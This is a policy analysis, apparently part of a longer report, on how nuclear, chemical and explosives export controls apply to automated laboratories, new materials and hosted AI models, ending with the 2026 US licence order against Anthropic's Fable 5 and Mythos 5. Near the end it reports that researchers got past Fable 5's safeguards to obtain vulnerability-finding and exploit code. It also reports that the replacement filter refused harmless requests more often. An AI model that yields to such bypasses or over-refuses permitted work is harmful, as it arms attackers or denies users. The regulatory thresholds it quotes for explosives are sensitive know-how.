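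**Intended use.** Whether the standard model needs a licence depends on what the buyer will use it for. The company needs one if the manager learns that the workstation is for a nuclear weapons programme, or if the government warns the company that it may be, but not if the university does want it for battery research. Because a buyer may hide the real use, the manager has to rely on signs such as an order that does not fit the customer's usual work.

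On this reading, a general-purpose robotic laboratory would usually need no licence under the nuclear lists. It would need one if a component meets a list entry, if somebody has adapted the laboratory for sensitive work, or if its use for weapons is known or suspected. A licensing authority that examined the actual machine might find more to control than the published wording suggests, particularly in the furnace.

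The catch-all control is also poorly suited to this sort of equipment. It works best when a buyer's purpose is settled at the time of sale, as it usually is for a reactor component, but people buy a programmable workstation because they can give it new goals. The university could state its purpose honestly, and two years later a different group could use the machine for something else that the export manager had no way of knowing about at the time of sale.

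### How the lists change

A technical experts group reviews the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) control lists when a committee of member governments asks it to. The experts consider whether entries are missing, obsolete or badly drawn, including whether they take proper account of new technologies. The NSG publishes the agreed changes on its website after its yearly plenary meeting, and every three years it sends a consolidated text to the IAEA for official publication. According to the NSG, each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA text.

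In 2025 the group changed its dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. They are on the list because plants that make heavy water can use them. The amendment lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match the machines' operating temperatures, and added helium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dates the updated list to July 2025. The IAEA published the consolidated texts on 21 April 2026, together with the decisions from 2023 and 2024. A government that waited for this publication would have begun to apply the 2023 changes more than two years after the group agreed to them.

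National lawmaking can take longer still. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a bulletin from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a US rule that brought in changes the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, so the older ones had waited at least three years. The group's last full review of its lists ended in 2013 with 54 amendments. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*, which covers adding those amendments to Canadian law, has a reference number from 2015. But not every government is slow at every stage. The UK government issued two editions of its consolidated list in 2025, in May and December.

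A delay of a year or two probably does little harm for turboexpanders, because such machinery changes slowly. Automated laboratories change faster. Within roughly one three-year publication cycle, the A-Lab at Berkeley went from a planning algorithm that revised failed recipes to language-model agents that proposed most of the experiments. Governments have begun to discuss such developments. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026) reports that the Australia Group discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies at its June 2026 plenary, but a discussion is still far from a control list entry that a customs officer can apply.

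### Clear rules and general-purpose tools

The best argument for lists is that they tell people in advance what the law requires. A small manufacturer can check a specification without an intelligence analyst's help, and a prosecutor can more easily prove how accurately a machine cuts than what its seller suspected. In their 2009 dual-use regulation (a version is reproduced in Eurlexa, 2014), EU legislators called common lists "essential elements for an effective export control regime".

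The lists are much more useful because 48 countries share them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and have agreed not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. This would be difficult if each country described controlled items differently. Common lists also prevent firms in strict countries from losing harmless business to competitors in lax ones, which makes it easier for governments to keep the controls in place.

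Control lists can also leave most trade unaffected. In the account that the IAEA circulated, the group reports that few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The group has an interest in showing that it places little burden on trade, but narrow entries are more likely to produce this result than a broad duty to license anything that might be useful.

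However, lists are slow to change, partly because any one of 48 governments can block an amendment that all the others want. A smaller group could move faster, but its list would cover fewer suppliers. Governments that act alone, as some have with the blocked Wassenaar controls, lose some of the uniformity that makes the lists useful.

Faster updates would not solve the problem of general-purpose tools, because it is unclear what a new entry should contain. The group wants its dual-use list to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". An entry for all robotic laboratories would do badly on controllability, because it would require licences for many sales to hospitals, universities and drug companies, and buyers can assemble similar equipment from parts that many firms make. A narrower entry would need a measurable feature that separates a worrying laboratory from a harmless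 one. The list already uses radiation hardening and explosives-safety ratings in this way, but they identify specialised equipment rather than a flexible laboratory that could work on many materials.

Governments could try measuring capability, such as the number of experiments a laboratory can run in a day. That would identify the most productive laboratories, most of which probably work on batteries, medicines and catalysts. What a laboratory is making is a better guide to risk, but licensing officers decide on an export before the buyer has run any experiments.

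## Do the lists cover materials that did not exist when they were written?

If an automated laboratory one day produces a material that no government has heard of, an export control list may already cover it, depending on the wording of the relevant entry. An entry that names particular substances will probably miss a new one, but an entry that refers to a chemical element or a level of performance can apply to a material as soon as somebody makes it. The published lists use different wording for explosives, structural materials in nuclear equipment and fissile material, so their coverage of new materials also differs.

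### Explosives: names and performance

The UK government's military list has about forty numbered entries for explosives, most of which name a substance. An entry covers any chemical with the same structural formula as the listed one, whatever its name. It also covers forms that contain water or unusual isotopes, and versions whose atoms have the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. The list extends to mixtures that contain a listed explosive, and to co-crystals, which are solids in which two or more explosives share one ordered structure, if at least one of those explosives is listed. If a laboratory only looked for better formulations of listed explosives, the list would therefore cover its products, however new they were.

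The list covers entirely new molecules based on their performance. One entry includes any explosive not named elsewhere if its detonation velocity exceeds 8,700 metres per second "at maximum density", or if its detonation pressure exceeds 34 gigapascals, about 335,000 times atmospheric pressure. Detonation velocity is the speed at which the reaction travels through the material, and detonation pressure is the pressure the reaction creates just behind its leading edge.

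The dual-use list has a second performance entry, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It covers explosives outside the military list if they have a crystal density above 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre and a detonation velocity above 8,000 metres per second. It also covers any mixture containing more than 2% of such an explosive. The group controls these conventional explosives because some nuclear weapons use them to compress the fissile core.

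Suppose a company invents an explosive called Q, which no list names and no army has used. It fires a test charge packed to slightly less than the maximum density and records a velocity of 8,560 metres per second and a pressure of 32 gigapascals. Both figures are below the military limits. But the velocity limit applies at maximum density, and explosives generally detonate faster when packed more tightly. The company calculates that at maximum density Q would reach 8,790 metres per second and 33.5 gigapascals. That velocity is above the limit, and exceeding either limit is enough for the entry to cover Q. The company therefore needs a licence to export Q as a military explosive.

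If the corrected velocity had been 8,400 metres per second, the military performance entry would not have applied, but with a crystal density of 1.86, Q would have met both conditions of the dual-use entry.

The military classification of Q depends on a correction of less than 3%, so two competent chemists could disagree about it. Even so, a performance limit works fairly well for explosives, because few civilian products need to detonate that fast. The limit is less useful for an explosive that weapons designers value for another reason, such as resistance to rough handling. If a new explosive had that advantage but only modest power, governments might have to list it by name.

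Until a new material is listed, other laws would still apply to it. The catch-all control covers unlisted goods intended for certain weapons uses. US federal law on domestic licensing defines explosives as products whose primary or common purpose is to function by explosion, so an American manufacturer would need a licence to make a new explosive, regardless of the explosive's performance.

### Alloys and fibres: strength and shape

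Strength is much harder to use as a test for structural materials, because aircraft makers, bicycle makers and surgeons also want strong, light materials. Nuclear suppliers are interested in them partly because gas centrifuge rotors have to withstand very fast spinning. To avoid requiring licenses for many ordinary engineering products, governments usually set a shape or size criterion as well as a strength threshold.

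The UK government's dual-use list, for example, covers an aluminium alloy if it is in the form of a tube or solid cylinder more than 75 millimetres across and is "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength of 460 megapascals at room temperature. Ultimate tensile strength is the most pull a material can withstand per unit of cross-section. The threshold for titanium alloys is 900 megapascals, with the same shape condition. For maraging steel, an exceptionally strong nickel-rich steel, the threshold is 1,950 megapascals, and the entry excludes pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every dimension.

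One entry covers carbon and aramid fibres for composites if their "specific tensile strength" is at least 235,000 metres. The unit is a length because this measure is strength divided by weight per unit of volume. A fibre at the limit could hang 235 kilometres straight down before its own weight broke it. Fibres that are stiff enough for their weight also qualify, even if they are weaker. The entry also covers narrow tapes and yarns of carbon fibre soaked in resin.

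None of these entries depends on a particular recipe. The aluminium entry would apply to an alloy that software proposed last week on the same terms as to one that aircraft makers have used for decades. This means the lists cover new materials well, but they have two limits that matter for automated laboratories.

The shape condition delays the control. The laboratories described earlier mostly make powders, films and pellets, and a few grams of a new alloy in those forms would not meet a condition such as a 75-millimetre tube. Under an entry of this kind, the alloy itself usually needs a licence only once a workshop has formed it into a controlled shape, after the inventive work is over. Information about how to make the alloy may be controlled sooner, because separate rules cover technology.

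The other limit is that most entries apply to a named family of materials. An alloy based on a different metal, or a new kind of composite, needs a different entry. Governments have written many such entries, some of which depend on the manufacturing process. One group of alloys is listed only if it is made from powder produced by one of nine named processes. If engineers invent a tenth, governments will have to consider adding it, just as they would a new substance.

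A general rule for strong materials would avoid the need for such amendments but would also cover a lot of harmless trade. The UK government's list instead warns exporters not to evade the control by calling raw metal stock a finished product.

For some nuclear-relevant materials the test is simpler, because the entry covers an element in nearly all its forms. The entry for beryllium includes the metal, its compounds, alloys that are more than half beryllium, articles made from any of these, and scrap, with a few exceptions such as gemstones. It therefore generally covers new beryllium compounds too. Entries of this kind should rarely become outdated, because new elements are made very rarely and only a few atoms at a time.

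### Fissile material: why it still has to come from somewhere

The rules for nuclear material are also based on elements and isotopes. The Zangger Committee's Memorandum A, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summarises, covers natural and depleted uranium, thorium, plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The definition does not depend on chemical form, so a new plutonium alloy or uranium salt would still be covered.

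Design software can't remove the need for fissile material either. Whether an atom can sustain a chain reaction depends on its nucleus, which chemical reactions leave unchanged. Software can therefore suggest a better uranium alloy, but not a way to make uranium chemically from other elements. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, so even with perfect separation, obtaining one kilogram of that isotope would require about 140 kilograms of natural uranium. A programme still has to enrich uranium, make plutonium or steal material.

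Specialists who have looked at theft reached a similar view. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, held workshops with nuclear security experts during 2025 and published its first findings in January 2026. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck is obtaining suitable nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge matters less. The experts worried mostly that AI could help people get past guards and barriers. They thought a capable model might piece together public information about a facility, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The Forum therefore suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the AI models themselves.

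This evidence is limited because the workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, not with a government that builds its own enrichment plant. They also excluded weapons development, because much of the relevant information is secret, so they did not test how much AI could help design a weapon. The Forum also represents AI companies, and it is convenient for them if the most urgent work is at nuclear sites. But its conclusion about material follows from the physics, so it doesn't depend on trusting the companies.

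For a state with its own programme, the more realistic concern is equipment. If automated laboratories helped such a state make strong alloys or fibres that it could not import, it could perhaps build an enrichment plant with fewer foreign parts. It would still need time, as well as uranium, a site and much other machinery, any of which inspectors or intelligence agencies might notice.

### Toxic chemicals: a list and a ban

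The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applies to new toxic chemicals without any amendment. The treaty's three schedules name chemicals and families of chemicals, and they largely determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban is much wider than the schedules. Under Article II, a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

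The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its effects on living things, regardless of its origin or how it was made. A poison designed by an AI system would therefore be banned as soon as someone produced it for use as a weapon. A small amount of the same chemical for research on antidotes could be lawful.

The treaty's ban can cover a chemical that its schedules do not list. The attackers who poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 used a nerve agent of the type known as Novichok, which was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon because they used it to poison people, so its use was illegal. The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add agents of this type to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. Until then, no state had to declare the agent as a scheduled chemical.

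The schedules list families of chemicals as well as individual ones. One family of precursors, which the UK government has copied into its export list, consists of chemicals with certain small groups of atoms attached to phosphorus. This description covers many molecules that nobody had made when the treaty's drafters agreed on it. But the families also leave chemicals out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, asked a group of experts to examine AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's report, says that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current control parameters. Governments could hardly schedule each one, let alone the 40,000 candidates that Urbina and colleagues' model produced, but the general purpose criterion means they don't need to.

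The criterion depends on intention, which is much harder to verify than a chemical's identity. Inspectors can compare a scheduled chemical with a state's declaration, but for an unscheduled one they have to judge whether the holder's explanation makes sense. Some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must also submit declarations, but only if they make tens of tonnes a year or more, which is far beyond the output of any automated laboratory described here.

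Recognising a new chemical is also difficult. Analysts usually identify a substance by measuring its spectrum, a pattern that works like a fingerprint, and looking for a match in a reference library. According to the OPCW experts, these libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules, so a new poison might have no match. AI may help, because models can now predict spectra for molecules that nobody has made. The experts recommend that OPCW staff explore such tools and use them to predict toxicity and stability too. This is probably the clearest case where design software could strengthen a control, though a predicted spectrum is useful only if accurate enough to tell similar molecules apart.

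Explosives have no equivalent of the general purpose criterion. Armies lawfully use them in large quantities, so governments could not ban every explosive intended for a weapon. Performance limits therefore matter more for a new explosive than any similar limits do for a new poison.

### When a property is only a prediction

Rules based on performance work only if somebody knows how the material performs. A design program may predict a property long before anyone measures it, and the published entries treat predictions inconsistently.

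| Wording in the UK government's list | Applies to | What decides the classification |
|---|---|---|
| A "theoretical" specific impulse above a set figure | Solid rocket propellants | A calculation |
| "Capable of" a set strength | Certain strong alloys | The strength the alloy could reach, even if nobody has hardened it yet |
| A set detonation velocity "at maximum density" | Unlisted explosives | Not stated; probably a test, with a calculated correction |
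| A set working life, measured by a named standard | Some alloys made from powder | A physical test |

Governments already use a calculated value to decide whether a solid rocket propellant is controlled. The control-list entry sets limits between 240 and 260 seconds for theoretical specific impulse, a measure of how much push a rocket gets from a given weight of propellant. Nobody has to fire a rocket to find out whether a licence is needed. But the entry covers only goods, so it does not apply to a formula on a computer, even if the formula's predicted performance is well above the limit.

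The alloys in the last row are the opposite case. Among other conditions, the nickel alloys must be able to carry a stated load at 650°C for at least 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. By comparison, the A-Lab's 2025 campaign lasted 53 days. Engineers presumably extrapolate from shorter tests, but an automated laboratory could invent such an alloy and improve on it several times before anyone had direct proof that the original met the condition.

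The entry for unlisted explosives does not specify whether a prediction is enough. On the most natural reading, the limit applies to how the substance would actually behave, whether or not anyone knows. An untested sample that would detonate at 9,000 metres per second would then need an export licence from the start. But the list's definition of explosives refers to substances that have to detonate "in their application", and a newly made molecule may not have an application yet. A company that shipped the sample without knowing how it would behave might break the law, and how far ignorance would excuse it depends on the country.

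Governments could remove the doubt by making a prediction count as a measurement. This would have the advantage of applying the control early, and models already predict some properties well. The OPCW experts cite a 2018 study by Luechtefeld and colleagues, whose toxicity model averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of test, with hazardous and harmless chemicals weighted equally. Repeated animal tests agreed with each other only 81% of the time.

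Even at that level of accuracy, predictions would be a poor basis for deciding what needs a licence, because most of the warnings would be false alarms. Suppose that a model screens 10,000 new molecules, of which 100 are dangerous, and classifies 87% of each kind correctly. It flags 87 of the dangerous molecules and misses 13, but it also flags 1,287 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its warnings are right. Only the 87% is a real figure, and a model would probably do worse on molecules unlike those in its training data. A prediction is still a good reason for a company to run a test or ask the licensing authority for advice.

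A self-driving laboratory could test a sample, record a value above a legal limit and move on to the next one without anyone reading the result. The material now meets the description in the list, but the list does not require anyone to report the result. No export takes place while the sample stays in the building. If the company later ships it to a partner abroad in a tray of 200 samples, its export manager needs to know about that result.

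The database may not contain a measurement of the property on the control list anyway, because laboratories measure what their research needs, which is often something else. The A-Lab's X-ray instrument, for example, helps to identify a powder but is little use for predicting how strong a tube made from it would be.

An automated laboratory can keep a fuller record than a human chemist keeps in a notebook. The OPCW experts mention digital audit trails as a possible benefit, but say this depends on how people design and govern the systems. With a complete record, an investigator could find out later which sample crossed a limit and when, instead of having to test whatever samples the laboratory had kept.

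## When does sharing a design, or access to an AI model, count as an export?

Someone can email the recipe for an automated laboratory's samples to another country even if the samples never leave the building. Governments control some of these messages through the part of export law that covers technology. The rules are fairly clear when one engineer sends a file to another, but much less clear when an AI model writes an answer for somebody abroad. That uncertainty became a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government required a licence for foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

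### Technology and technical assistance

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of technology covers technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training, instruction and consulting. Members are supposed to examine a transfer of technology as closely as a transfer of the item it relates to, so far as their own laws allow. "Development" includes design research and prototype testing, so much of a self-driving laboratory's work on a listed material could produce controlled technology.

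Controls on technology can apply before anyone has formed an alloy into a listed tube, because they cover the information needed to produce the tube. Suppose a company's automated laboratory discovers a heat treatment that gives an aluminium alloy the listed strength, but has made only a few grams of the alloy. The company may need a licence to email the heat treatment abroad, even though the sample is the wrong shape for the entry on alloys. Licensing officers would have to judge whether a result from such a small sample is information needed to make the tube, and they could reasonably disagree.

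Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, a company exports technology if it sends the technology out of the EU electronically, describes it over the telephone, or makes it available electronically to people outside. The EU treats technical assistance more leniently. A European who helps with a listed item needs a licence only if the item may be for certain uses, chiefly chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, missiles to deliver them, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. The authorities can warn the provider of such a use, and a provider who already knows of one must tell the authorities. The same rule applies when a European helps a visitor inside the EU who lives elsewhere.

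The United States makes no legal distinction between tangible and intangible transfers, according to a State Department statement in *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It also goes further than the EU in controlling what people share within its borders. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, explaining controlled technology to an Indian citizen in the United States can be an export to India, unless the listener is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

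The State Department has an equivalent rule for military technology. In 2009 a court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison, partly for breaking this rule by letting graduate students from China and Iran work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

Military explosives mostly come under the State Department too, and its rules on assistance are unusually strict. An American who helps a foreign person design or make a listed explosive is providing a "defence service" and needs approval, even if the help draws only on public information. This rule fits an AI system that assembles published facts into useful advice much better than any rule about secret documents does. But the department wrote it with human advisers in mind, and it is unclear whether a company "furnishes assistance" when its software answers a question that no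 employee has read.

### American help with foreign nuclear work

The US Department of Energy has its own rules on nuclear assistance, known as Part 810. The Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) abroad without the Secretary of Energy's authorisation. Part 810 gives standing authorisation for many kinds of civilian work in a list of friendly countries. Americans must apply for specific authorisation to work in other countries, or to do sensitive work such as enrichment and reprocessing in any country.

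Part 810 covers know-how as well as documents, so a person can violate it without shipping any equipment. It also applies when foreign nationals receive nuclear technology inside the United States. In the first criminal case of its kind, the engineer Allen Ho pleaded guilty in 2017 to recruiting American nuclear experts to advise a Chinese state-owned power company without authorisation, and received a two-year sentence.

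A company whose AI system helped a foreign engineer design fuel for a power reactor could face the same question. The Department of Energy could read the word "indirectly" to cover such help, but it would also have to decide whether a company takes part in a project merely because someone there uses its general-purpose software. The case would be much clearer for a company that had adapted a model for reactor design and sold it to a foreign utility than for one whose chatbot could answer some nuclear engineering questions.

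### Published information and fundamental research

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the EU and the US government all exempt information that is already public, and each has some exemption for research. Without these exemptions, a physics lecture could need an export licence. The exemptions depend on whether a scientist may share the work freely, and only loosely on how dangerous the work is.

Berkeley Lab, which runs the A-Lab, has a flowchart for staff called the *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree*. The first question is whether the technology is published, or intended for publication, without restriction from any sponsor, author, inventor or government agency. The next questions cover anything that might rule out the fundamental research exemption, such as military funding, confidential inputs, unpublished inventions, closed source code or limits on foreign participation.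 Separate questions cover nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, and technology for uranium enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water.

The wording of the research exemption differs between countries. US rules exempt "fundamental research", including applied research and engineering, if researchers ordinarily publish the results. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the EU exempt "basic scientific research", which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical goal. A European laboratory looking for a better battery would have trouble qualifying, though it could rely on the exemption for public information once it published.

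Automated laboratories make these exemptions harder to apply because they produce far more data than anyone publishes. A university might run 350 experiments, describe the best dozen in an article and leave the rest on a server. Under the US rule, results count as fundamental research only if the researchers intend to publish them, so the unpublished runs may fall outside it. A start-up that does the same work and keeps the results as a trade secret gets no exemption. The exemption covers only the results of the research, so a controlled manual used to set up the laboratory's equipment stays controlled.

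### A design file, a cloud laboratory and a model's answer

An engineer in Germany or the United States who emails a colleague abroad the dimensions, alloy and heat treatment for a tube on the nuclear dual-use list is exporting that information. Unless the information is public or otherwise exempt, the engineer has to follow the licensing rules for the destination country. The same rules apply whether a person or a program designed the tube.

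If the engineer puts the file in a shared folder that the colleague never opens, whether that counts as an export may depend on the country. In the EU, making technology available to someone outside the Union is itself an export. US regulators have said that potential access is not a release, since nobody has yet learned anything. A company with offices in both the EU and the US could therefore break EU law through an arrangement that would not, by itself, be a release under the Commerce Department's rules.

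In the second case, a company in Brazil pays a cloud laboratory in Texas to make and test twelve versions of a strong alloy. The laboratory exports nothing by receiving the recipes, and the company does not import the furnace by renting time on it. If the laboratory posts the samples to Brazil, it exports goods and checks them against the control lists as usual. If it sends back only the results, it may still export technology, because data showing which treatment gave the alloy the strength specified in the control lists could be information needed to produce a controlled item.

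The law is less clear about the service itself. If a Texas scientist explains to the customer why some samples cracked, that could be technical assistance. If the laboratory's software writes the same explanation, it is easier to treat as part of the results file. An EU laboratory would also have to consider the rule on assistance, which covers testing and "any other technical service". That rule applies only to listed items, and only if the laboratory knows of a weapons use or the authorities have warned it of one. None of these rules requires a licence simply because a foreigner controls the robots.

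The third case is a person abroad who asks a hosted AI model about a controlled material. The model runs on its developer's servers and sends back text. If that text contains controlled technology, there is a good argument that the developer has exported it, just as an engineer would by sending the same words. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an article on the Anthropic dispute, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the Commerce Department defines technology as information "necessary" for the development or use of a controlled item, which arguably covers the outputs of AI models.

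Many of a model's answers would be exempt from export controls because they repeat published information. Answers that combine published facts into something nobody has published are harder to classify. A chemist who did this would probably know it, but a developer whose model answers millions of questions a day cannot practically check each answer against the world's literature. Such an answer may also be wrong, as most of the A-Lab's recipes were, and a recipe that does not work is hard to call information necessary for making anything. The developer might therefore not find out whether it had exported technology until somebody in another country tried the recipe.

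Ignorance isn't a complete defence, because US authorities can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent. Criminal cases do require proof of intent. The developer would presumably argue that the user caused the export by asking the question. The definitions of "technology" and "export" don't settle who is responsible when an AI model writes the information on request.

### Nuclear information that US law restricts from its creation

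Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out at home. No official has to classify it, so people often call it "born secret". The Act defines this information, called "Restricted Data", as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified.

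The U.S. government has applied the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules to private research. In 2001 the Department of Energy announced that it had classified some information about a laser method of enriching uranium as Restricted Data. Scientists at an Australian company had invented the method themselves, without copying an American secret, but it fell within a field that the Act covers.

Under the ordinary meaning of its definition, Restricted Data can include text written by a machine, because the definition refers to "all data" and does not mention an author. If a model produced a correct detail of a weapon's design that had not been declassified, the detail would have the same status as if a physicist had written it down, even if the model had inferred it from public sources.

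Punishing somebody for it would be harder. The main criminal provision on communicating Restricted Data applies to a person who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or who has reason to believe the data will be used that way. A model cannot be charged, so prosecutors would have to prove one of these about an employee, a company or a user. A developer who had seen repeated warnings about such answers would be easier to prosecute than one who was surprised by the first.

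The courts have also never resolved whether the Constitution allows the government to restrict what a private person deduces from public facts. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge issued an injunction against publication, but the government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information, and no appeal court ruled on the question. AI makes the question more pressing, because software can now do some of that deduction for anyone who asks.

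Some of the guides that officials use to identify Restricted Data are classified, so an AI developer without security clearances cannot check its model's answers against them. It needs the government's help to find out what the model should not output. The doctrine would not normally apply to a new conventional explosive or a toxic chemical, however dangerous the recipe.

### The order to Anthropic

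Export controls on the use of AI models were mostly theoretical until Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint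 of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The concern was cyberattacks, not materials. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique involved only routine defensive work and that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Sacks and Anthropic both had an obvious interest in their version. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent?*, Hoefer (2026) adds that one report attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access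 to Mythos. Hoefer also notes that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS does not have to publish a draft or ask for comments first. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes this as the first time export controls had restricted access to an AI model.

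Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The Harvard Law Review web essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither fits well. One, section 744.22, is a regulation on military-intelligence uses that concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better, but leaves open whether letting someone use the model is an export.

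### What, exactly, did Anthropic export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have wanted to control. They lead to very different licence requirements.

| Treated as the export | Whose access it would restrict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy | Foreign employees who work with the files, and anyone who is sent them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
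| Answers containing controlled information | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter identified no such answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Lutnick's letter is closest to the last row, where the government's case is weakest. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that a Fable user sees only a reply, not the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that access which does not reveal the underlying technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not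 clearly cover such access.

The government's best reply is that a user can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without ever receiving its weights. The user sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have copied its models this way, so the company could hardly deny that the risk is real.

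The *Harvard Law Review* essay, by contrast, compares a hosted model with object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If object code is not a release even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a hosted model a release. The comparison is most useful in cases involving foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. But even abroad, a person who uses a hosted model does not receive the program.

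Copying a model through distillation also takes a great many questions. That risk might justify controls on bulk access, or on customers whose pattern of use suggests copying. But a tourist who asks Fable 5 to translate a menu has not obtained its capabilities, so the risk does not justify requiring a licence for every foreigner.

Treating individual answers as technology avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not refer to outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. It adds that answers that do not yet exist are at most potential access. These are good objections to the June order but not to the theory, because a future order could name the items. Nuclear equipment would suit such an order better than cyberattacks, because the control lists already describe hundreds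 of items in measurable terms and have matching technology entries.

Such a narrower order would still depend on the developer's ability to recognise a controlled answer. If the developer's filters were poor, the government could argue that only a general restriction would work. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have had to justify the June order this way, as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate.

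The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for widely disseminated software. This is less convincing, because if users never receive the model, as in the argument about release, Anthropic has not obviously disseminated it. The government could also have used sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

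In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument later. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and if officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous capabilities, this was the cautious course. This argument reasonably explains why a government would want such a power, but it doesn't address whether Congress had granted it.

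### How the order ended, and the lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter granting this permission, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", a term licensing officers ordinarily use for goods that might end up with the wrong buyer.

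The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing, faster reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while wider access was still under discussion.

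In its letter of 30 June, the government told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the export of the models, "including deemed export", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government did not concede the legal point, and its wording is consistent with the view that foreign access had been an export all along.

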